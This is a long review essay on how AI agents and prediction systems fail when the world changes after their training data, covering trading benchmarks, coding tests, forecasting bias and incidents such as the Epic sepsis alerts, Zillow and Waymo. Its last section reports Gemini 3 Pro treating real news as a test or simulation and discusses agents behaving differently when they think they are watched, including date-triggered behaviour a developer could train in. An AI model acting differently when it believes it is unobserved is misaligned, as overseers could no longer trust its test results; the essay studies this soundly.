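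In another test, the researchers altered the agents' inputs, such as by removing news or replacing prices with random ones. Between 69 and 82 percent of predictions stayed the same, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents were recalling memorised data. But all the test dates were before the training cutoff. If the agents also ignored altered inputs on dates after the cutoff, when they had nothing to recall, memorisation could not be the reason.

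A training experiment gives better evidence that memorisation can produce such a fall. The researchers trained two small models on stock data that included the test period. Accuracy on that period rose from 52 to 72 percent for one model and from 55 to 77 percent for the other, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. Memorisation therefore probably explains part of the agents' lower returns after the cutoff, but these experiments cannot show how much is due to changes in the market.

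Researchers can also try to block recall by hiding what the data refer to. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) masks data on large Chinese companies at four levels and tests the masking with ten attempts to identify what was hidden. It also splits the agents' returns into the part due to stock picking and the part that any similar portfolio would have earned. Most of the returns came from the second part. One model's stock picking added almost nothing, and the others' lost money. However, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* warns that masking can leave subtler cues in place.

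### Rising and falling markets

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the same agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. Its testing program, FINSABER, includes companies that later left the stock market, because a test on today's famous companies would favour past winners. The table compares the agents with buying the same stocks and holding them. The first two columns are for randomly selected stocks. The last two show the Sharpe ratio, averaged over several ways of selecting stocks, for years when the S&P 500 rose or fell by at least 20 percent.

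| Strategy | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio, rising years | Sharpe ratio, falling years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The researchers conclude that the agents are too cautious when markets rise and too aggressive when they fall. The evidence on falling markets is thin, because the index fell by about 20 percent or more in only two of those calendar years, 2008 and 2022.

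An agent that expected current conditions to continue would do worst just after the market turned, but yearly averages cannot show this. ARIMA, a standard forecasting method whose fitted equation does not change with time, had a positive Sharpe ratio in rising, falling and sideways markets. So a stationarity assumption alone does not explain the agents' poor results.

Most of the test period lies before the cutoff, so these results don't compare performance across it. Memorisation should have helped the agents, yet they did poorly. Models may remember famous stocks much better than obscure or delisted ones, which could explain why these results seem to conflict with those in *Profit Mirage*. When Li, Kim and colleagues tested only four famous companies, both agents earned higher annual returns than buy and hold on Tesla, though not on the other three.

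FINSABER also shows how unreliable short tests are. FinMem's developers reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for Tesla over about six months. When FINSABER retested the same months, FinMem scored 0.40 with GPT-4o and 0.93 with GPT-4o mini. The half-years in *Profit Mirage* are just as short. All five of its agents did worse in the later period, which makes the result more reliable, but they shared one model and one market, so these are not five independent results.

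### Live markets

Models cannot have memorised the outcomes of a live test, because those outcomes have not happened yet. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) cites the DeepFund experiment, in which even leading models lost money managing a fund in real time. It also warns that nobody can repeat a live test under the same conditions, and that the same model can make very different trades between runs. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) can be repeated because it replays recorded markets from January 2026. On this benchmark, a language-model agent could lose heavily while a simple trading rule made money, but it has only four episodes.

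A loss in a live market does not show that an agent has become worse, because there is no earlier result to compare it with. The cause is often unclear too. In the Alpha Arena contest, six models each traded with $10,000 of real money. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), the organisers publish profits and losses but not detailed records of how the agents operate. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether an agent relied on an outdated expectation. *LiveMACE* (2026) records more of the process and compares versions of an agent with different features, such as memory, in the same live market.

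The software around a model can also matter more than the model, as *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) reports from Agent Market Arena, another live test. Researchers would therefore have to run models with different cutoffs in identical agents to compare them.

### Code for the wrong version of a library

Programmers build on libraries, collections of ready-made functions whose names and options change between versions. These changes have dates, and a program can check whether the new code works. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 problems involving 26 Python libraries. Each prompt states which version to use. When one problem asked for a chart made with version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn library, GPT-4o mini used an option, "bw", that this version had replaced.

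The table shows the percentage of problems that five models solved without help, with documentation found by a search program, and with a second attempt after seeing an error from a sample test.

| Model | No help | With documentation | After seeing the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |
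| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6 | 52.4 | 61.3 |

Documentation added 6 to 10 points for these models, and might have helped more if the search had not missed about half of the relevant documents. Error messages helped more than documentation, as they can for terminal agents when a changed environment makes a command fail. These models are all old now, and current ones may do much better.

Misra and colleagues deliberately chose versions released between 2014 and 2023, most of which the models had probably seen in training, so the experiment does not test changes after the cutoff. The models therefore mainly had trouble choosing among several versions they had learned. The version number in the prompt works like the year in Zhao and Zhu's biographies, and the models often failed to use it.

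Newer work could supply test problems for a proper comparison across the cutoff. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) pairs 830 outdated functions from 33 libraries with their replacements and examines when calls to the old functions stop working. Researchers could choose functions replaced before and after a model's cutoff, then test the model with and without current documentation. If documentation helped much more with the later changes, missing knowledge would be the likely cause of the errors. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) instead uses a language model to retire tools in simulated websites, instructing it to choose realistic cases and suggest workarounds. This gives experimenters more control, but the changes are again invented.

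### Whether forecasts lean towards no change

Expecting today's value to last is different from expecting the rules behind it to stay fixed, although models that assume a fixed world might also lean towards forecasting no change. Suppose weekly demand for bearings averages 100 and this week's demand is 120. If a fifth of any deviation from the average normally carries over to the next week, the best forecast is 104. A forecast of 110 implies that half carries over, so it overstates how long this week's high demand will last, even though the rule behind demand never changes.

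In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), researchers showed models a series of numbers and asked for the next two. The smaller models' forecasts implied that deviations last longer than they really do, a mistake people also make. The error was greater when the true carry-over from one number to the next was low.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) gave models a demand-forecasting task in which some shifts are temporary and others permanent. A good forecaster should largely ignore the latest figure when most shifts are temporary, and move the forecast almost all the way to it when most are permanent. The models reacted too much in the first case and too little in the second, again like people. A fixed-world assumption would predict the underreaction to permanent shifts, but not the overreaction to temporary ones. The models seem to distinguish too weakly between stable and unstable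 conditions, rather than always expecting no change.

Studies also disagree on whether models prefer the status quo. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which models preferred change on average and another in which they preferred the status quo. Even if these results agreed, they would be weak evidence about whether models assume stationarity, because a model can prefer the current option without believing it will last.

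Comparisons with human forecasters do not settle the question either. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that experts far outperformed OpenAI's o3 on real events. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. The paper compares o3's score of 0.1352 with the experts' median of 0.0225. But the experts' mean was 0.1573, so if o3's score is also a mean, as Brier scores usually are, o3 did slightly better on average.

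Human forecasts are also not independent of the models' training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between models' error patterns and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. The paper suggests that the models inherited human biases, so a model and a crowd could underestimate change in the same way.

A better test would compare the predicted chance of change with how often things actually change, because overall accuracy can hide a strong bias towards no change. Suppose suppliers change their terms in 10 percent of months. A forecaster that always gives a 10 percent chance of change has an average Brier score of 0.090, while one that always gives 2 percent scores 0.096. The second underestimates change fivefold, but its score is only about 7 percent worse.

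### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on old text can be tested over a much longer period after its cutoff. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They measured its prediction error on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The error rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

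Descriptions of later events might be harder for any model to predict. *A Language Model from 1913* addresses this by also testing a modern model, on a different set of events. The modern model's error stayed flat or fell slightly for recent events, so the rise in the old-text models' error comes from what their training data lacked. That rise could still reflect new names and vocabulary as much as unexpected changes in how the world works.

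Talkie's own predictions are more informative. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that it predicted a 2026 of railways and steamships, with a ten-day voyage from London to New York. Fast liners were already crossing the Atlantic in about five days by 1930, so the prediction describes a world already out of date at the model's cutoff rather than simply extending 1930 conditions forward. Talkie also rated a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though its output included a warning about tensions that could start one.

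Talkie may have made the old-fashioned prediction because its training data pool a century of text. *Chronologic* (2026) found that Talkie is only modestly good at imitating the style of a requested decade, and that its nineteenth-century passages tend to sound too modern. A model that blends periods could write about the past in too modern a style and also predict a future that is too old-fashioned. But the steamship prediction is a single answer, and popular writing of the time may have contained similar predictions.

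Even these models were trained on some later text. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie had learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, probably from misdated documents or later introductions to old books. In tests by the developers of the 1913 model, old-text models correctly recalled at most 0.9 percent of events after their cutoffs, even by a lenient standard. But this is weak evidence that little later text leaked into the training data, since the 1913 model recalled at most about a fifth of the events before its cutoff.

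### Detecting a change in logged decisions

Pooling data from different periods causes a similar problem when an agent learns from records of decisions. Suppose a company has 100 weeks of records and split its orders equally among three suppliers throughout. Terms changed after week 50. The table shows the average profit per order.

| Supplier | Weeks 1–50 | Weeks 51–100 | All 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
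| A | $10 | $0 | $5 |
| B | $0 | $10 | $5 |
| C | $6 | $6 | $6 |

An agent that pools all the records chooses supplier C, even though A was best before the change and B is best now. This choice loses $4 on every order, and more data with the same mixture would only make the agent more confident in C.

A statistical test can check for such a change before the agent learns a policy. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) describes an early method, which compares the performance of the policy that produced the records just before and just after each date, and flags the date if the difference exceeds a threshold. In this example it would flag no dates, because average profit across the three suppliers is $5.33 in both periods.

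Li and colleagues, who studied the medical interns, avoid this problem by comparing the value of each action in each state. This value includes the rewards that follow later if the agent acts as well as possible. Their test works as follows:

1. For each possible date of change, except those near the start and end, estimate every action's value once from the earlier records and once from the later ones.
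2. Measure the difference between the two estimates, either as an average or as the largest difference for any state and action. Multiply it by √(f(1 − f)), where f is the share of the records before that date. This gives less weight to dates that leave few records on one side.
3. Take the largest result over all the dates.
4. Simulate how large this result would be by chance if nothing had changed, and report a change if the real result is too large to be plausible.

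In the supplier example, an order affects only its own profit, so an action's value is its average profit. Splitting the records at week 50 gives a largest difference of $10. Multiplying this by the weight, √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, gives 5. Splitting at week 25 mixes old and new terms in the later group, where Supplier A's average is $3.33. The difference is then $6.67, and the weighted result is about 2.9. The test therefore selects week 50.

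Li and colleagues find the most recent change by applying the test to longer and longer stretches of records, each ending at the present, until it first detects a change. In the example, an agent trained only on the records since that change would choose supplier B.

The test can detect both gradual and abrupt changes, but it cannot detect an improvement in a supplier the company no longer used. A result of "no change" can also mean that there are too few records to detect one.

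## Reports from deployed systems

Unlike experiments, reports from deployed systems cover changes that researchers did not select, such as a pandemic or a power cut. They can establish that a failure happens outside the laboratory, and a good report traces the steps that led to it. But people publish the strange conversations and not the ordinary ones, so a collection of reports gives no failure rate. It is also hard to show that a stationarity assumption caused a failure, because nobody can rerun the same events without the change.

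### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, got access a day early and told the model the date. The model, whose pre-training data ended in 2024, replied that he was trying to trick it. According to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana republished, Karpathy then showed it news articles, images and search results. The model called them AI-generated fakes and listed the details that supposedly proved it.

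Karpathy eventually noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's Google Search tool. After he turned it on, the model confirmed the headlines he had shown it, accepted the date and apologised.

Some caution was reasonable because, without search, the model had only the user's word and files that the user could have forged. But developers release a model months after its training data end, and people use it for months or years after that, so the model should have treated a date in the following year as plausible. It also went beyond expressing doubt and claimed to see signs of forgery.

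The model rejected news from the user and accepted the same news from its own search. If this is typical, a purchasing agent might reject a new price list in a message but accept it from a tool. Karpathy's single conversation was not a controlled test and can't establish that the behavior is typical.

Users of Google's developer forum have described similar behaviour in other versions. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model's reasoning attributed dates in 2025 to a fault in the user's system clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologised, then described April 3, 2025 as about a year away. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a coding agent offered to add reference links to a user's website. None of the links worked, and the agent explained that it had assumed 2026 was in the future. The Gemini web app gave the same user current links. The user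 wondered whether Google had trained the two differently, but the web app may simply have searched the web.

These reports fit Google DeepMind's finding that the responses used in fine-tuning can teach a model to doubt the date. Another user's post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, describes the model treating a newsletter about real events as fiction set in 2025. Only the case of the dead links shows a mistaken date affecting an agent's work.

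### How a chatbot decides whether to search

Karpathy had left the search tool off by accident. In most chatbots, software decides whether to search, and it can decide wrongly.

On January 3, 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT said the capture had not happened. Perplexity said Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and suggested that reports of his capture were misinformation. According to Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, had told *Wired* that such models are inevitably stuck in the past.

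*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cutoff, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). The center argues that ChatGPT would have kept giving outdated answers if the cutoff were the real limit. But when the center's researchers entered the same prompt on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so the center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search.

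Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots do not do it for every question. An automated routing system uses signals from the question and its context to determine when to search. The companies do not disclose how this system works, and it may skip a search when the training data are not enough to answer the question. Perplexity told *Wired* instead that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center explains that the model then used less computation on the question and that its answer could be based on outdated data.

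The center also objects to the confident tone of the denials, which may persuade people that someone has deceived them when the news is true. It rejects *Wired*'s advice to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past, because users cannot see or control the signals that determine whether a chatbot searches. OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic all advertise access to current information. In the center's view, a company that advertises this has sold a defective product if its chatbot fails to search when asked a plain question about current events.

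The Tow Center is right that old training data alone cannot explain the error, which required both an outdated model and a failure to search. Its evidence that decisions about whether to search are inconsistent is weaker, because conditions had changed by January 5. There was more news coverage to find by then, and OpenAI may already have fixed this particular problem, as Marcus supposed after he got a correct answer only a couple of hours after reading about Barrett's test. Measuring inconsistency would require sending the same question many times within the same hour.

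Whether this counts as a stationarity assumption depends on what caused the wrong answer. If ChatGPT answered from memory because it treated the presidency of Venezuela as a settled fact, it acted as if nothing had changed. A fraud filter that cuts computing power can lead to the same wrong answer without any assumption about whether the world has changed.

Either way, the confidence was unjustified. Suppose a country's leader stays in office for five years on average, with a constant chance of leaving. The formula Merimi and colleagues use for aging observations then gives a probability of 1 − e^(−16/60), or about 23 percent, that the leader has left office within 16 months of the cutoff. The question was further evidence that something had changed, since people seldom ask about a president's capture for no reason.

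Models in the *STALE* experiments usually accepted outdated premises in questions, whereas here two chatbots rejected a correct one. Making models more sceptical of users would help with the first problem but worsen the second, while having them check the premise would help with both.

Other reports from 2026 are mixed. Republic World (2026) put the same questions about Maduro to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, and reported on January 5 that most of the answers were accurate. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a personal blog post from April, records a long exchange in which ChatGPT still would not accept that Maduro had fallen. The exchange suggests that the problem outlasted any quick fix, but one person's conversation is little evidence of how often newer models fail.

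### The sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

Some older prediction systems are better documented than any chatbot conversation. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates a hospital patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital set it to raise an alert when the estimate reached 6 percent. Nurses and doctors act on the alerts, but the model is not an agent because it does not choose actions itself. Its estimates are useful only while patients' measurements relate to sepsis roughly as they did in the training data.

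*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that a hospital's committee for clinical AI turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. The pandemic had filled hospitals with patients whose fevers came from a virus, which the paper says fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. It uses the term *dataset shift* for this kind of mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use.

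Nurses noticed the problem first. In the hospital's own account, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek writes that they reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' impression against records from four health systems. They aligned the data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

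| Week | Patients per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. That alone would raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, there would have been only 953 alerts a day, or about 14 percent of the remaining patients, so the rest of the increase must have another cause.

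The extra alerts could have been false alarms, as dataset shift would predict. But more than a quarter of hospitalized COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short. The records confirm that the alerts became a burden, but not that the model had become less accurate. The accounts are also not independent, because Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee, is an author of both papers and the person Piatek quotes.

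The number of alerts is easy to monitor because nobody has to check which alerts are correct. But a change can make a model miss additional sick patients and flag an equal number of additional healthy ones without changing the total. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend that committees also monitor accuracy, and that clinicians report when a model's predictions conflict with their own judgment.

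Their checklist also covers less obvious changes than a pandemic. For example, when hospitals moved to a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes, some definitions changed, so a model built on the old codes could fail in the same way as an agent whose "quantity" field starts to count boxes. For seasonal diseases, the checklist suggests using different models at different times of year.

### Zillow's forecasts and its managers' offers

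Unlike the hospital, which could turn off its alerts at once, the American property website Zillow was committed to its predictions for months. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Zillow aimed to be a "market maker, not a market risk taker", according to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire. Chief executive Rich Barton acknowledged on an earnings call that this required forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021).

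On that call, Zillow (2021) said it had believed it could do so because of tests with historical data and simulations. Like cross-validation on old records, such tests cannot show whether a method will still work after the market changes.

On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced that it had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes between July and September for more than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the following quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy, presumably because it had already agreed to the purchases. It closed its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

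Barton blamed the forecasts, calling their error rate "far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021). A buyer whose forecasts are always 3 percent too high can lower every offer by 3 percent, but a correction based on past errors will fail if the forecasts are 3 percent too high one quarter and 8 percent too high the next. On Barton's account, the mistaken assumption was that the forecasts would stay about as accurate as before. The likely change was the pandemic's effect on the housing market. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quotes a housing economist as saying that "COVID broke our models".

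This account is probably incomplete. The appendix to a petition that Zillow (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court includes a lower court's summary of investors' allegations against the company. They claimed that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster, with managers adding up to 7 percent to the algorithm's prices. The number of homes Zillow bought more than doubled in a single quarter, but the company publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand.

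The figures in that summary allow a rough estimate of how much the managers' additions could have contributed to the loss. Zillow said it would write off up to $569 million on nearly 18,000 homes, or about $32,000 each. It planned to sell some 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. At that price, the maximum addition of 7 percent would be $28,000. If managers had added the maximum to every offer, they could have caused most of the loss even with a perfect forecast. The summary does not give the average addition, but an average of 2 percent would account for about a quarter of the loss.

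The investors also alleged that Zillow paid contractors less and gave them smaller jobs, so many of them declined the work. Unrenovated homes piled up, which raised costs and left the company exposed if the market slowed. Zillow attributed its low revenue that quarter to limited capacity to renovate and resell homes. An analyst's article, *Zillow Exits iBuying* (2021), calls the failure "a Zillow problem" and points to the speed of growth. In its last full quarter, Zillow bought more houses than in the previous 18 months combined. Delay and growth would have made any forecasting error more expensive.

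Even if the forecasts were at fault, the housing market may have been stationary. Prices could always have been this unpredictable, and a company with about three years of experience could have underestimated that. Zillow could test this by comparing the algorithm's prices, before managers added anything, with what the homes later sold for. If the errors were steady for years and then moved in one direction in 2021, outdated forecasts would be the likely cause.

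When Zillow stopped making new home purchases in October 2021, it blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later, analysts at KeyBanc reported that it was listing many homes for less than it had paid. The courts have not decided between the explanations. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit decided only that the investors could sue as a group. Zillow agreed in October 2026 to settle the case for $212.5 million, according to *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026). If the court approves the settlement, there will be no trial to establish what went wrong. Zillow also had reasons besides its forecasts to close the business. Buying homes offered too little return and served too few of its customers, according to its *Letter to Shareholders* (2022).

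### Waymo's cars in a power cut

A system can also fail when it recognizes that conditions are unusual and asks for help. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Social media videos showed several of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

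Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), maintains that its cars could handle dark traffic lights. They treat each one as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before proceeding. With so many lights out, requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

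Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. They relied on the assumption that requests would stay rare enough to answer quickly. This assumption was part of the procedure around the cars and need not have been in the driving software. It broke down because the service had gradually outgrown the procedure and the power cut then made many cars send requests at once.

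A queue of this kind fails with little warning. Suppose staff can answer 2,400 requests an hour. At 500 or 2,000, they keep up and the cars hardly wait. At 3,000, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after one hour a new request waits 15 minutes. Success in small power cuts is therefore poor evidence that the system will cope with a large one.

This complicates the usual advice that an agent should check when it is unsure. In the purchasing example, calling the supplier cost $50 and was clearly worthwhile. If a port closes and every customer calls on the same morning, the call may take all day. An agent that assumes checking will always take the same time and money as before is making a stationarity assumption about its own safeguard.

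Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began sending all its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It is also adjusting the confirmation procedure to the service's current size and revising its emergency plans.

The account explains how the failure happened better than most do, but it comes from the company responsible. It gives the number of dark traffic lights the cars passed, but not how many cars got stuck or for how long, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The new information about power cuts should help in the next one, but not in a flood or earthquake that left the power on and still made hundreds of cars request help at once. The changes to the confirmation procedure may therefore matter more.

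## Whether outdated assumptions make agents unsafe

Many outdated assumptions waste only time or money, but others can put people at risk in at least three ways. An agent may give advice based on a safety limit that has since changed. Its developers may rely on a safety guarantee calculated from old data. Or the agent may mistake an unfamiliar present for a test and conclude that its actions have no real effects. The evidence on outdated safety limits is little more than an anecdote, but simulations provide good evidence that guarantees can stop holding. Models that called the real internet a simulation have attacked real systems, although old training data seem to have played only a small part.

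### Old exposure limits

While studying knowledge cutoffs, Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model based its guidance on US standards with higher, less protective thresholds. Its answer left out the European Union's limit of 15 micrograms, set in February 2024, and any warning that the information might be old. The researchers estimate that the model's training data end in October 2023, four months before the new limit.

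This is a single answer, and either of two errors could explain it. A factory in Ohio does not have to follow an EU limit, so the model may have assumed the wrong country rather than the wrong year. A better test would name the country and use limits that regulators changed on known dates, some before the model's training cutoff and some after. If the model gave the current limit for the earlier changes and the old limit for the later ones, outdated knowledge would be the likely cause. The test should also cover limits that regulators have relaxed, because an outdated answer would then be too cautious. Where regulators mostly tighten limits as evidence of harm accumulates, outdated answers will more often be unsafe than too cautious.

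A web search might have found the new limit, but Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search tools may not recognize when a question like this depends on the date. A question about a limit does not sound like news, unlike one about the capture of a president. The lack of a warning that the limit might be outdated also matters, because a safety officer who knows that a limit dates from 2023 can check it.

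### Guarantees calculated from past data

A developer who wants to replace a working policy can use past data to estimate how well the new one would have done. Statistical methods can then guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the new policy is no worse than the old one. But the guarantee holds only for the conditions under which the data were collected. If those conditions have changed, the new policy may be worse even though the calculation was correct.

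Suppose the purchasing agent's current policy saves 8 percent every quarter. Over the past five quarters, a proposed policy would have saved 14, 12, 10, 8 and 6 percent. The average is 10 percent, so a test that weights all quarters equally favours switching to the proposed policy. But if the trend continues, the proposed policy will save only 4 percent next quarter.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, propose a method called SPIN that takes such trends into account:

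1. It splits the past data in two. It uses one part to search for a promising new policy and the other to test it, because a policy can look good by chance in the data that led to its selection.
2. It estimates how well the new policy would have done in each past period by reweighting the recorded results. If the old policy chose supplier A half the time and the new one would choose it 80 percent of the time, each order from A counts 1.6 times. Each order from supplier B, the only alternative, counts 0.4 times.
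3. It fits a curve to these estimates over time. The curve can combine several waves, so it can capture seasonal patterns. A method that assumes stationarity in effect fits a flat line.
4. It extends the curve to the period when the new policy would be in use. To find the margin of error, it takes the gaps between the estimates and the curve, flips their signs at random, adds them back to the curve and fits a new curve. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how far off the forecast could be.
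5. It makes the same kind of forecast for the current policy, and switches only if the new policy's lower limit is above the current policy's upper limit. Otherwise, it keeps the current policy and collects more data.

The last step uses the current policy's upper limit because that policy's future performance is uncertain too. To keep the total risk of a harmful switch at 5 percent, the method allows each limit a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong.

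Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated system that recommends products to a user whose interests change with the seasons. The table shows how often each method led to worse results than the original policy. The target was at most 5 percent.

| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes stationarity | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
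| Trend forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed stationarity failed most often when drift was slow. Fast drift made the results so erratic that this test rarely reached the confidence level needed to approve a new policy, and the original usually stayed in place. Slow drift was harder to distinguish from stable conditions. Forecasting the trend without a safety test was even worse, because the method acted on forecasts that could be badly wrong.

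Because SPIN is cautious, it improved less on the original policy when there was no drift, by an average of 0.62 compared with 0.85 for the test that assumed stationarity. With drift, SPIN improved more than that test did, by 0.18 to 0.28 compared with 0.07 to 0.12. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the patient's response to insulin changed over time, the two methods improved treatment about equally, but only SPIN did so safely. Performance in this simulation did not always follow the kind of curve that SPIN assumes, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its assumptions.

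SPIN does not protect against sudden changes, such as damage to a robot or a supplier's bankruptcy. It also assumes that the agent's own actions do not cause the drift, so it could fail for a purchasing agent whose large orders push up a supplier's prices. It needs data on every action, so it cannot show how a supplier that the agent never uses would perform, and monitoring has the same limitation.

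Performance may not follow a smooth trend even when the rules change slowly. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, no reward is larger than 1, and the probability of any next event changes by at most 0.05 percentage points between episodes. Chandak and colleagues proved a bound that still allows a policy's total reward to change by up to 9.9 from one episode to the next, out of a maximum possible total of 100. They therefore assume directly that performance changes smoothly, which is a stronger assumption than slow change in the rules.

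In SPIN, "safe" means no worse than the current policy. If a patient's response to insulin changes so much that the doctor's original dose becomes dangerous, SPIN may find no replacement that passes its test and leave the dangerous dose in place.

Nguyen and Huynh's 2026 method for hidden robot faults uses a fixed minimum reward instead. It subtracts a safety margin from the reward a policy is predicted to earn on a new task, and the robot uses its fallback if the result is below the minimum. For a 10 percent risk of error, the margin is three standard deviations. If the predicted reward is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, the result is 70. With a minimum of 75, the robot uses the fallback even though the policy would probably have earned more than that.

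This guarantee depends on a correct model of what can change. The method allows for at most one weakened motor, so it gives no guarantee if two weaken or if the floor becomes slippery. The fallback must also keep working after the change, unlike Waymo's overloaded confirmation requests.

The evidence for this route to harm is good but limited. The mathematics explains why a guarantee can lapse, and Chandak and colleagues show it happening, but only with simulated patients and customers and with drift they chose themselves. The hospital's sepsis alerts show that conditions can change abruptly in practice, which SPIN is not designed to handle.

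### Taking the present for a test

A model that doubts the date may conclude that someone is testing it. In early 2026, a user published excerpts in which Gemini 3 Pro reasoned this way about ordinary news. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly but reasoned that the search results suggested "alternate reality or satire". When asked about the vice president, it called the results "almost certainly simulated" and supposed that someone was testing how it handled future scenarios. The prompt gave the current date, which the model took as further evidence of a test.

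In Karpathy's conversation, Gemini 3 accepted the date once it could search the web. Here it had search results and still doubted them. The user reported that its answers were nearly always reasonable, because it responded as if the supposed scenario were real. These excerpts therefore show a mistaken interpretation but no harm. Like other published conversations, they don't show how often the model fails.

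An agent that mistakes real work for a test could behave better or worse, perhaps depending on what it thinks the test is for. A purchasing agent that takes a 2026 price list as a sign that its honesty is being tested may be especially careful to report its own errors. If it instead thinks that the suppliers are invented, it may place a $500,000 order without checking the seller, because no real money seems to be at stake.

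Even the better behaviour would be unreliable, because it could disappear once the agent treated the situation as real. A developer can also train a model to behave differently depending on the apparent date, so good behaviour on the date used in a test does not guarantee good behaviour on later dates.

### Attacks on real people and systems

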